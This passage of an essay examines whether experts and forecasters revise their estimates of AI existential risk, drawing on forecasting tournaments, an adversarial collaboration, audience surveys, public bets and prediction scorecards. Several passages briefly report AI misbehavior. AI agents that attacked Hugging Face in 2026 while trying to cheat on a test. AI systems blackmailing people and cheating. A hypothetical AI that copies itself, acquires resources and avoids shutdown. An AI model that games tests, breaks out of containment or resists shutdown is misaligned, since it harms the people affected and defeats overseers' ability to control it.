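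People who have left companies have sometimes done well. Kokotajlo's next project was *AI 2027*, which made him far better known than he had been at OpenAI. Gebru founded a research institute with about $3.7 million from charitable foundations. Both had support from outside the companies they had criticized, so a dissenter whose views have no outside supporters might find it harder to get another job.

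OpenAI gave Paul Christiano a board seat in September 2026, a few weeks before it dismissed the three researchers. Axios reported that around the time he joined, he publicly warned that people could permanently lose control of superintelligence. But managers can't dismiss a director the way they can an employee, so his freedom to say this is weak evidence about how freely a junior researcher can speak.

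## Do opposing experts move closer when they argue or when evidence arrives?

The 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had much less at stake than AI company employees, who can lose shares or a job if they fall out with their employer over risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament online from June to October 2022, and one participant recalled teammates as mostly anonymous usernames. About half the participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. The institute paid both groups to try to change each other's minds.

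### Four months of paid persuasion

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains the design in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made private forecasts. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. People could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they won cash prizes if their teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so the institute also paid bonuses for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

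At the start, the median AI expert gave a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%, so the gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6.

Both groups became less worried, so the superforecasters moved away from the experts' view even as the gap between their estimates narrowed. Good news that halved everyone's estimate would also have halved the gap, without either group persuading the other. Karger says that news during the tournament may explain the change and doesn't put much weight on it. The experts' estimate was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the institute itself reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active.

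Dropouts could also have shifted the medians. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the experts' median could have fallen even if nobody changed their mind.

The format may have made persuasion harder too. Participants commenting on the announcement complained that replies often took more than a week, and one suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Karger remembers unproductive exchanges in which an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the risk and a superforecaster dismissed it as one philosopher's opinion. In more productive exchanges, someone pointed out a forgotten fact and the other person revised a forecast.

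A more basic problem is that all these numbers may depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey, the institute asked several hundred members of the public the same question about AI and extinction, and their median answer was 2%. After the same people saw a list of very unlikely events with known probabilities, their median fell to one in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop. When a later version left out the smallest probabilities, several people chose the lowest number on the list, so they may have meant only "very unlikely" all along. The experts and superforecasters didn't take this test and are probably more used to small probabilities, but such a large effect still makes it hard to know how much a move from 6% to 3% means.

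### What the short-term questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate overall as experts forecasting in their own fields. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters were further off.

| Result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
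|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

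These results couldn't settle the argument about extinction. People who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long term than people who did badly. Karger had half expected this, because the most and least worried participants had made surprisingly similar short-term forecasts. The outcomes therefore gave little evidence about which group was right.

### Two months of structured disagreement

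The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a more structured method called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree run a joint study to find out why they disagree and what would settle it. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. They asked both groups for the probability that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

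Participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well, yet the concerned group's median estimate had fallen only from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to politicians and the public taking AI risk more seriously since the release of GPT-4, rather than to the skeptics' arguments.

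Even the small movement that remains is hard to interpret. The institute chose these people because their views were far apart, and people with extreme first answers tend to give slightly less extreme ones when asked again. The sample was also tiny, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, helped find the concerned participants. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

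Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind on the larger issue. The one expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

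The effect is so small partly because the skeptics, according to Karger, gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. Karger says it would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. By the averaging rule, not finding it should lower their estimate only to about 0.09%. A skeptic who hears every year until 2030 that AI can't yet do these things will therefore, rightly, hardly change their estimate.

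But a tenfold increase is a large change of mind, and the skeptics said in advance what would cause it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 came closer to these abilities than anything in 2023, though breaking out of a test is not the same as resisting shutdown. Asking the same 11 skeptics again would show whether they have moved as far as they said they would.

Evidence that would have swayed one group would often not have swayed the other. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, while the skeptics wanted evidence of lethal new technologies or of an AI system seeking power in harmful ways. AI's near-term effect on the economy mattered little to either group.

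Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because when someone sensible changes their mind, it suggests that surprising new information has come to light. That is a good reason to change one's own view, but if everyone waits for their peers to go first, a whole group may react late.

### Agreement about the longer future

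The two sides were much closer on some other questions.

| Question | Skeptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

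Severe harm here includes extinction, the loss of half the human population and a large fall in well-being. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. They say the skeptics spread the risk more evenly over a thousand years.

Timing can't explain everything, though. If the skeptics' 30% were spread evenly over the millennium, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times their 0.12%. They must have expected the risk to be higher after 2100, or expected harms short of extinction or permanent collapse. The concerned group believed that a more intelligent species tends to wipe out less intelligent ones, as people did with many large mammals. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

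Some skeptics were still worried. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most people dying called for the same policies. So two people whose p(doom) differs 150-fold can still want governments to do much the same thing.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields rarely convert anyone either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had taken part in them. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which comparing their probabilities before and after wouldn't capture.

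### What happened when nobody had to argue

The June 2026 report on AI timelines shows more clearly how people respond to events. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of experts and superforecasters. In the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026, it asked them how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They answered on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

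Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Unlike in the tournament, the superforecasters, who were the more doubtful group, moved more than the experts, and toward them. Participants had lived through nine months of AI progress, and the survey didn't ask them to debate, although they may have read one another's arguments elsewhere.

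The averages don't show that answers moved in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by as much. Some of this may just be inconsistency, since people asked to rate something twice rarely give exactly the same answer.

The institute hadn't asked this panel about AGI before, so the report is weaker evidence about timelines than its title suggests. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In the 2022 tournament, experts had expected advanced AI in 2046 and superforecasters in 2060. The superforecasters seem to have moved closer to the experts, but the two studies defined the milestone differently and questioned different people.

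People who expect AI to have a larger effect do not necessarily fear it more. On the panel, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's overall impact on the United States over 20 years to be positive. People can agree that AI will matter as much as electricity or agriculture but disagree completely about p(doom).

Forecasters with a public record to defend have also changed their estimates as events unfolded. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) collects dated estimates from named people. They mostly moved AGI closer in 2023 and 2024 and further away in 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved it closer again. The collection is informal and includes its own author, and the forecasters may have copied one another. But it suggests that people can publish a timeline and still revise it in either direction.

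### An evening with a pessimist

Short arguments can change people's minds about risk if they haven't heard them before. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys from before and after the event, which asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

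Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The change depended heavily on how much they already knew.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

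This is weak evidence that experts are harder to frighten or more stubborn, because there were only ten of them and the 20% who moved down were two people. If experts had been as likely to move up as the next most informed group, there would still have been about an 8% chance that none of the ten moved up. The surveys also asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard several new arguments might have realized how little they had known and ticked "a little", which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

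The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to attend an event about a book that predicts that everyone will die, and before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already around 50%, compared with 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Some may have raised their answers because they felt the event called for it. Soares both spoke at the event and co-wrote the study, though anyone can check the arithmetic. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, including self-selection and the small number of experts.

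Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that the experts were closed-minded. Someone who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to change their estimate when they hear it again.

### Three explanations for staying apart

The economist Robert Aumann proved that if two perfectly rational people start from the same assumptions, and each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then their probabilities must be equal. The experts in these studies may have disagreed without anyone being irrational, because, as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes, it is doubtful that real people start from the same assumptions.

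Different assumptions can keep people apart even if they read the evidence in exactly the same way. Let *k* be how many times likelier a piece of evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Then

new odds = *k* × old odds.

The concerned group's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and the skeptics' 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832. Suppose both see a worrying result that is twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't (*k* = 2). Both should double their odds, which moves the concerned group to 33% and the skeptics to 0.24%, and widens the gap between them from 20 percentage points to 33. To reach 20%, the skeptics would need evidence about 208 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't, which a forum discussion is unlikely to provide.

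Weak evidence and entrenchment would both produce this lack of movement. If *k* was close to 1 for everything people learned in those months, nobody should have moved much, whatever they believed at the start. But an entrenched participant who saw a result with *k* = 10 and treated it as *k* = 1 would also report an unchanged number.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, favor an explanation close to entrenchment. They suggest that tournament participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-term forecasts but ordinary short-term ones, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimates do suggest a distorted picture of other people's views, but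 the forecasts have an innocent explanation. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that rapid exponential growth looks much like no growth at first. Someone who sincerely expects disaster in 2050 could therefore expect an ordinary 2024.

The conditional forecasts from the adversarial collaboration can help distinguish entrenchment from different starting assumptions. A skeptic who said they would raise their estimate to 1% after a particular finding, and does so when it comes, was only starting from different assumptions. One who stays at 0.1% and finds fault with the evaluators is more likely to be entrenched. Philip Tetlock used this method with political experts, who generally changed their estimates less than their earlier answers required.

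None of these studies isolates the effect of public commitment. Most participants had no book or organization to defend, and none were randomly assigned to publish their estimates under their own names. Some may still have been defending their friends' views, since about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. But people who argued for months with little public stake in the answer still moved very little. A famous researcher who leaves a debate with the same p(doom) is behaving much as they did, so fame may not be the reason.

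## Does public commitment bind pessimists and skeptics equally?

The stock analysts Beshears and Milkman studied underreacted to news by about the same proportion whether they had been too gloomy about a company or too hopeful. If AI researchers behave the same way, a published p(doom) of 90% should be as hard to give up as a published p(doom) of zero. Critics say that safety researchers need the danger to be real because their standing depends on it, and safety researchers say that people who build AI need it to be imaginary for the same reason. Since the accusation fits both sides equally well, it can't be used to determine which is wrong.

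But the analysts all had the same kind of job and saw the same quarterly results, whereas pessimists and skeptics have different things to lose, and events test their views in different ways.

### What each side would lose

If AI turned out to be harmless, a researcher who had spent ten years on alignment would be an expert on a problem that didn't exist. Against the charge that researchers entered the field for gain, its defenders argue that hardly anyone looking for money or fame would choose AI safety, and that people with these skills can easily find other work. That is a good answer, but it does less to explain why researchers stay. After ten years, a researcher's friends, invitations and authority may all come from the field, and a better-paid job elsewhere wouldn't replace them.

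Pessimists often say they would love to be wrong. Violet Hour, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that they could be wrong in two ways. If a researcher gives catastrophe an 80% chance and an unexpected discovery then solves alignment, their warnings were still reasonable at the time. It would hurt much more to learn that alignment had always been easy and that they had reasoned badly, because their projects would then have been worth less than they thought and their colleagues would have been mistaken too. Violet Hour doesn't claim that pessimists make more mistakes, and adds that people have plenty of incentives to hold more optimistic views.

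Some pessimists would also have to face the effects of their warnings on other people. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 essay by a longtime member of the LessWrong community, describes people there asking whether it is ethical to have children and seeing no point in saving for retirement.

A skeptic who helped to build AI could find it harder to change their mind, because they might have to accept that their life's work had made a catastrophe more likely. Bengio has said that he looked away from the risk because he wanted to feel good about his work. *Global catastrophic risk and the drivers of scientist attitudes towards policy* (Hyams, 2022) analyzed interviews with leading AI and biotechnology researchers, many of whom highly valued pursuing interesting research for its own sake. A researcher like that who came to accept the risk would lose the freedom to follow a problem wherever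 it led. Skeptics who don't build AI have less to feel guilty about, but a well-known critic of AI hype could lose readers by changing their mind.

A person's financial stake in the AI risk debate depends more on their employer than on their opinion. Evan Hubinger warns of extinction and works for Anthropic, an AI company, and many skeptical professors own no shares in AI companies. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen divided people who call for AI regulation into "Baptists", who believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who profit from the rules (SiliconANGLE, 2023). His firm invests in AI companies, which may earn more without the rules. According to Scientific American, some researchers also suspected that charitable funding linked to effective altruism had influenced how AI Impacts framed its survey questions about extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered that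 at least one survey should ask what researchers think about that risk.

One real difference seems to be that pessimists have a reason to welcome evidence against their view, while skeptics have no similar reason. Nearly everyone wants to live, and for pessimists, unlike skeptics, this conflicts with the wish to have been right. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world before 2030. The terms, which Caplan published in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, required him to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets. Many pessimists also like technology and would be delighted to hear that superintelligence was safe to build.

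Nobody has measured how strong this reason is, and fear can be absorbing too. The 2025 essay suggests that some pessimists may be "excited and transfixed by the horror", but acknowledges that this would be hard to prove or disprove.

### Who stays to argue

Skeptics may also have less invested in the subject. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, quotes a fellow forecaster who compares the debate to Christian apologetics. Believers spend years refining the case for God and answering objections, while most people who find it unconvincing do something else. Similarly, an engineer who thinks the case for AI doom is nonsense is unlikely to spend years writing a rebuttal. The full-time experts will then mostly be believers, and their arguments will look better than the engineer's even if the engineer is right.

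The forecaster adds that having better-prepared answers doesn't make the believers wrong, since defenders of evolution were also far better prepared than creationists. But it suggests that the typical skeptic, who hasn't built a career on the question, could change their mind without losing much. Famous skeptics have more to lose because they have published their doubts for years.

A skeptic who expects pessimists to have better-prepared arguments can discount every good argument for pessimism, and so become impossible to persuade. Sempere, who put the chance of doom at about 10%, noticed this and wondered whether he had bound himself into a situation in which he "can't update". Similarly, a pessimist who thinks that a well-behaved AI is hiding its intentions can discount its good behavior as evidence that it is safe.

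### How much five quiet years prove

Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 50% chance over the next ten years and another gives it 1%, and both think the chance is the same every year. An observer trusts them equally, so she starts by giving each forecast a weight of 50%. Then five years pass without a catastrophe.

Under the 50% model, the chance of getting through ten years safely is 0.5. The chance of getting through half that time is √0.5 = 0.707, because 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5. Under the 1% model it is √0.99 = 0.995. The observer multiplies each model's starting weight by the chance it gave to what happened, then divides by the total. The weight on the 50% model becomes

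(0.5 × 0.707) / (0.5 × 0.707 + 0.5 × 0.995) = 0.354 / 0.851 = 42%.

The observer's estimate of the risk over the following ten years falls only from about 26% to about 21%. Longer quiet periods lower it further, but slowly.

| Quiet years | Chance under the 50% model | Chance under the 1% model | Weight on the 50% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 99.5% | 42% |
| 10 | 50% | 99% | 34% |
| 20 | 25% | 98% | 20% |
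| 32 | 11% | 97% | 10% |

Most pessimists expect the danger to grow as AI improves, which makes early quiet years even less informative. If the pessimist had put only 5% of the probability on the first five years and the rest on the next five, the weight on their model would fall only to 49%.

An extinction within the five years would raise the weight on the 50% model to 98%, but nobody would be alive to make that update. Skeptics therefore can't lose credibility over an extinction they said wouldn't happen, while pessimists lose a little with every quiet year. Even if the 50% model is right, someone who predicts every January that the world will survive the year has a 93% chance of being right each time. A smaller disaster would leave survivors, so it could badly embarrass a skeptic.

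Some philosophers doubt that quiet years count as evidence at all, because survivors can only look back on a past without an extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. They were writing about asteroids and supervolcanoes, but taken to its limit, their argument would keep the observer at 50%. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the record is biased in this way. Thomas's view seems stronger here, because the observer was alive at the start and, under the 50% model, had a 29% chance of not reaching year five. The two sides disagree only about whether the answer is 50% or 42%.

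*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that pessimists stop and seriously reconsider if 2028 arrives and the situation feels "basically like it does today". A reader replied that most people with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period and expected nothing terrible by 2028. In the example above, the 31 months between the essay and January 2028 would lower the weight on the 50% model only to 46%. The author admits not knowing how to define "basically like it does today", and the events of 2026 have made that harder. A pessimist could argue that the attack on Hugging Face changed the situation, and the author could reply that people are more alarmed than ever but still alive.

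Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky gets around part of the problem because the optimist pays first. Yudkowsky received $100 in 2017 and owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still around on January 1, 2030. That is like borrowing at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone could accept it without being very sure of doom. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a similar bet, in which Caplan gave Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500 on the same date. Colbourn is effectively paying over 18% a year, which is hard to explain unless he believes in the danger. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes another prepaid bet he took, with someone who puts the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. But a pessimist can collect only the money in advance. He can't get public credit for being right, because nobody would be left to give it, while Caplan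 can announce that he won if the world survives.

### Claims that can fail within months

Claims about what AI can't do can be tested much sooner. After ChatGPT got a D on his labor economics midterm, Caplan argued in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promises. He bet Matthew Barnett $500 that no AI would get As on at least five of six such exams by January 2029. Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, an A. Caplan wouldn't have been surprised by a C that year or a B in three years, but he hadn't expected an A so soon. He wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that base rates had "clearly failed me" and put his chance of winning at 10–15%, but he didn't concede.

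Yet in 2026 he still scoffed at the idea that AI would cause human extinction. He hasn't contradicted himself, since an AI's ability to earn an A in economics is little evidence of whether it would kill anyone. But he revised his claim about AI's abilities within three months and kept his claim about extinction for at least nine years. The difference between the claims can explain this, but differences in temperament can't, because the same person made both.

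Fixed terms also restrain people who expect fast progress. Alexander (2025) bet that image generators would soon be able to produce certain difficult pictures. Attempts in January 2024 did not meet the terms, and he had to wait until ChatGPT 4o met them in June 2025.

One counterexample can refute a skeptic's claim that models will never do something. LeCun and Marcus have made many such claims, so they have a long public record of errors. A critic who had only called AI overhyped would have a cleaner record but would have told people less. Waiting can't refute a pessimist's claim that models will eventually do something, but pessimists take a similar risk to the skeptics' when they name a year.

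Barnett, who took the other side of the exam bet, expects rapid progress but not doom. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run an AI company, object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about systems weaker than superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives because companies trained it to act friendly. Barnett and his coauthors compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings in cookies plans to poison the office.

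Barnett and colleagues have a point about predictions, but their own alternative is nearly as flexible as the view they criticize. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI systems blackmailing people, cheating and praising Hitler as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do all of these things. Since people have done almost every kind of harm, it is hard to think of AI misbehavior that this reply wouldn't cover. The attack on Hugging Face by agents trying to cheat on a test didn't settle the matter either. Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) as a plausible risk, and Yudkowsky had long warned of AI that understands what people want and does something else.

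*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) treats the lack of an explosive takeoff in AI's abilities as evidence against the idea, and rejects the reply that AI hasn't yet reached the critical threshold. That reply does excuse any delay unless the person making it names the threshold. But the paper also endorses the view that self-improvement looks irrelevant "under current training regimes", and the word "current" provides a similar excuse if the methods change. Less than a year later, METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, which isn't an explosion but makes "irrelevant" look wrong.

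Two people can make a vague dispute testable if both want to. Caplan thought AI would do nothing dramatic soon, while Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thought it would change the world economy for good or ill. Caplan called this description "vague poetry". *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms they agreed on. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, the world economy is at least four times or at most half its 2024 size. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. The bet makes sense for Karnofsky if he thinks the chance of such an outcome is more than one in six. Even this carefully worded bet tests whether AI has a large effect on the economy but not whether it is dangerous, because Karnofsky would win through either a boom or a collapse.

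### Warnings that change the outcome

When people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the warning can look mistaken. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers before the year 2000, little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the money was necessary. They could at least compare countries that had prepared a great deal with countries that had prepared less. The warnings about AI concern the whole world, so there would be no similar comparison to make.

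Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of an AI catastrophe over ten years at 30% without new safety rules and 5% with them, while a skeptic puts it at 1%. If governments pass the rules and no catastrophe happens, the result hardly favors either view, because the pessimist gave it a 95% chance and the skeptic gave it 99%. *Consider chilling out in 2028* anticipates that people could use similar reasoning to excuse *AI 2027*, by saying that the scenario changed the future because so many people read it. To support that claim, they would have to identify a particular decision that the scenario influenced and explain how that decision slowed AI down.

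Skeptics can also cite a decade without an AI disaster as evidence for their view. Many expect engineers to fix dangerous faults in time, and engineers may do so partly because pessimists frightened them. Pessimists will then credit their warnings, while skeptics will say the problem was always manageable.

### Where the pull differs

The wish to look consistent, loyalty to friends and pride in their own reasoning probably make both pessimists and skeptics reluctant to change their minds, though no experiment has compared how strongly. Both can also make claims too vague to be proved wrong. A clearer difference is how often evidence tests their views. New models regularly prove capability skeptics wrong, while people on either side of the extinction debate can go decades without a decisive result. A decade without a catastrophe also improves a risk skeptic's reputation whether or not the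 skeptic was right, so anyone worried about how they will look later has a reason to state a low p(doom). Pessimists' colleagues may push them to state a higher one.

Pessimists and skeptics can be equally honest and still differ in how often they change their minds, so counting changes of mind wouldn't show which side is more honest. A person's current p(doom) should equal the probability-weighted average of the values they might hold later. Someone at 1% should therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%, because 0.1 × 10% is already 1%. An honest skeptic will probably never make a large revision, while an honest pessimist at 50% is certain to make one if they live to see the question settled.

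## What makes it cheaper to change one's mind in public?

A researcher who has promised a new estimate every quarter doesn't have to decide whether a change of mind is big enough to announce. Readers expect a new number, so a slightly different one doesn't look like an admission of error. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update its forecasts quarterly. Its first quarterly update began, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" It also gave Kokotajlo's and Lifland's figures separately, so either could change his estimate without first persuading the other.

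### Revising on a schedule

The best evidence for revising views on a schedule is indirect. The most accurate people in the forecasting tournament revised their forecasts often and by small amounts, but they did so by choice, so their results don't show that a schedule would make other people more accurate.

Each updated forecast also gives reporters another chance to say that forecasters are backing down. Newspapers did this in January 2026, when they compared the year the AI Futures Project had previously considered most likely with the output of its new model. Forecasters can make this mistake less likely by putting the old and new medians side by side at the top of each update, with the reason for the change.

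Updating on a schedule can't ensure that people report what they believe. Paul Christiano described an imaginary forecaster, Bob, who gives a recession a 75% chance in January but privately believes 50% by February. If Bob sticks to 75% and the recession comes, he looks smarter than Alice, who said 50%. If he drops to 50%, he looks inconsistent and gets little credit either way. So he says 70% and lowers his forecast gradually over the following months. Christiano called this sluggish updating. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Bob is lying about what he believes, not learning slowly.

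Mowshowitz thinks Bob's incentives are even worse than that, because people punish mistakes and inconsistencies they can prove. Bob therefore does best if he avoids clear statements and leaves no record of his earlier ones. Penalizing him for updating too slowly could backfire, because he might then not update at all. It would also punish some honest forecasters. Suppose that if an event is coming, there is a 1% chance each day of seeing a sign of it. After 70 days without a sign, an honest forecaster's odds should have fallen steadily by about half (0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49), and an observer could not tell that decline from Bob's.

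A good scoring rule removes the reason to lie. Under the tournament's Brier score, where lower is better, Bob can expect a score of 0.50 if he reports the 50% he believes and 0.58 if he reports 70%. But Mowshowitz argues that this works only if Bob is judged on nothing but the score, and nobody can score a p(doom) for decades. He recalls a financial firm that told employees on their first day that it would fire anyone who lied, even about a probability. By his account, this solved Bob's problem there, though subtler distortions remained. An employer can enforce such a rule more easily than an audience can.

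### Naming the test in advance

Researchers can also say beforehand what evidence would change their minds. Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, tested a version of this with difficult anagrams. Some participants predicted their performance before the task, and others reported a prediction only afterward. Those who predicted beforehand were further from their actual results, and they changed their opinion of their own verbal ability more. Faulty memory of their first self-ratings didn't seem to explain the difference. People who predict afterward can persuade themselves that they expected roughly what happened, and so learn little from the result.

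People usually rate a study more highly when they like its conclusion. In the last experiment, some participants committed to an evaluation of new scientific studies before they knew the results. Ebersole found no relation between these participants' initial beliefs and their evaluations, and they also updated their beliefs more than those who had not committed.

This seems to contradict Falk and Zimmermann's experiment with the peas, in which writing down a guess made students less willing to revise it. But those students had committed to an answer, and they could go on defending it because, unlike the anagram players, they didn't learn the true result before guessing again. In the last experiment, people had committed to a standard for judging evidence, so anyone who wanted to look consistent had to apply it. A p(doom) published on its own is more like the guess about the peas. If a researcher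 also publishes a test that would change the estimate, wanting to look consistent becomes a reason to revise it when the test calls for it.

Participants can still avoid changing their minds by blaming the test. In one of the anagram studies, how much people updated was related to how valid they thought the task was. Updating more is also an improvement only for people who would otherwise have updated too little. A promise to other people can also help someone keep a belief. Townsend, in *Staying true with the help of others*, examines how people make themselves accountable to others in order to keep a belief they expect to be tempted to drop. That may be sensible for someone who expects to hear clever but bad arguments, but it will also protect the belief from good ones.

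The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk named findings that would raise their estimates. Christiano did the same in 2022 as part of a bet.

### Yearly scorecards

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight. He has graded them every January since and has promised to continue until 2050. He colors each date to show whether he was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also has headings for what he nearly got wrong and what he had missed eight years earlier. Readers would notice if he had nothing to put under such headings one year.

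That summer, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, graded seven more predictions before their dates had arrived. Six had proved correct. For example, he had predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He admits he was "too optimistic" in the seventh, that tourists would be making regular suborbital flights by 2026, although his introduction to the spaceflight section says both predictions graded there had proved correct.

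All six successes were predictions that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction comes true even if the thing never happens, so it tests only whether Brooks was too pessimistic about technology. He doesn't always read his dates that way. He says his predictions of a home robot no earlier than 2030 and 2035 are "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated one, but a delay can't make them false. He would have told readers more by also giving a latest year.

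The harder disputes are about whether an achievement fulfills a prediction. Early in 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but aren't what people had originally promised. His main example is Waymo, whose taxis have no driver but rely on people who can send them instructions remotely. The distinction is reasonable, because he had meant cars that drive themselves. But he invented the category after the cars appeared, and he alone decides what belongs in it. He had also predicted that 50 big US cities wouldn't have driverless taxis before 2028, and he relaxed that test in his opponents' favor by agreeing to count services like Waymo's. He then declared himself right 18 months early because he expected Waymo to reach only about ten cities in 2026.

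Readers also argue about how to measure progress. In a discussion of Brooks's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, published in January, one reader objected to judging progress in quantum computing by the largest number a machine has factored. Brooks is now dropping the long tables and will mention each old prediction when its date comes up. This is reasonable, since he has graded every prediction dated before 2030, but it will be harder to see his whole record at once.

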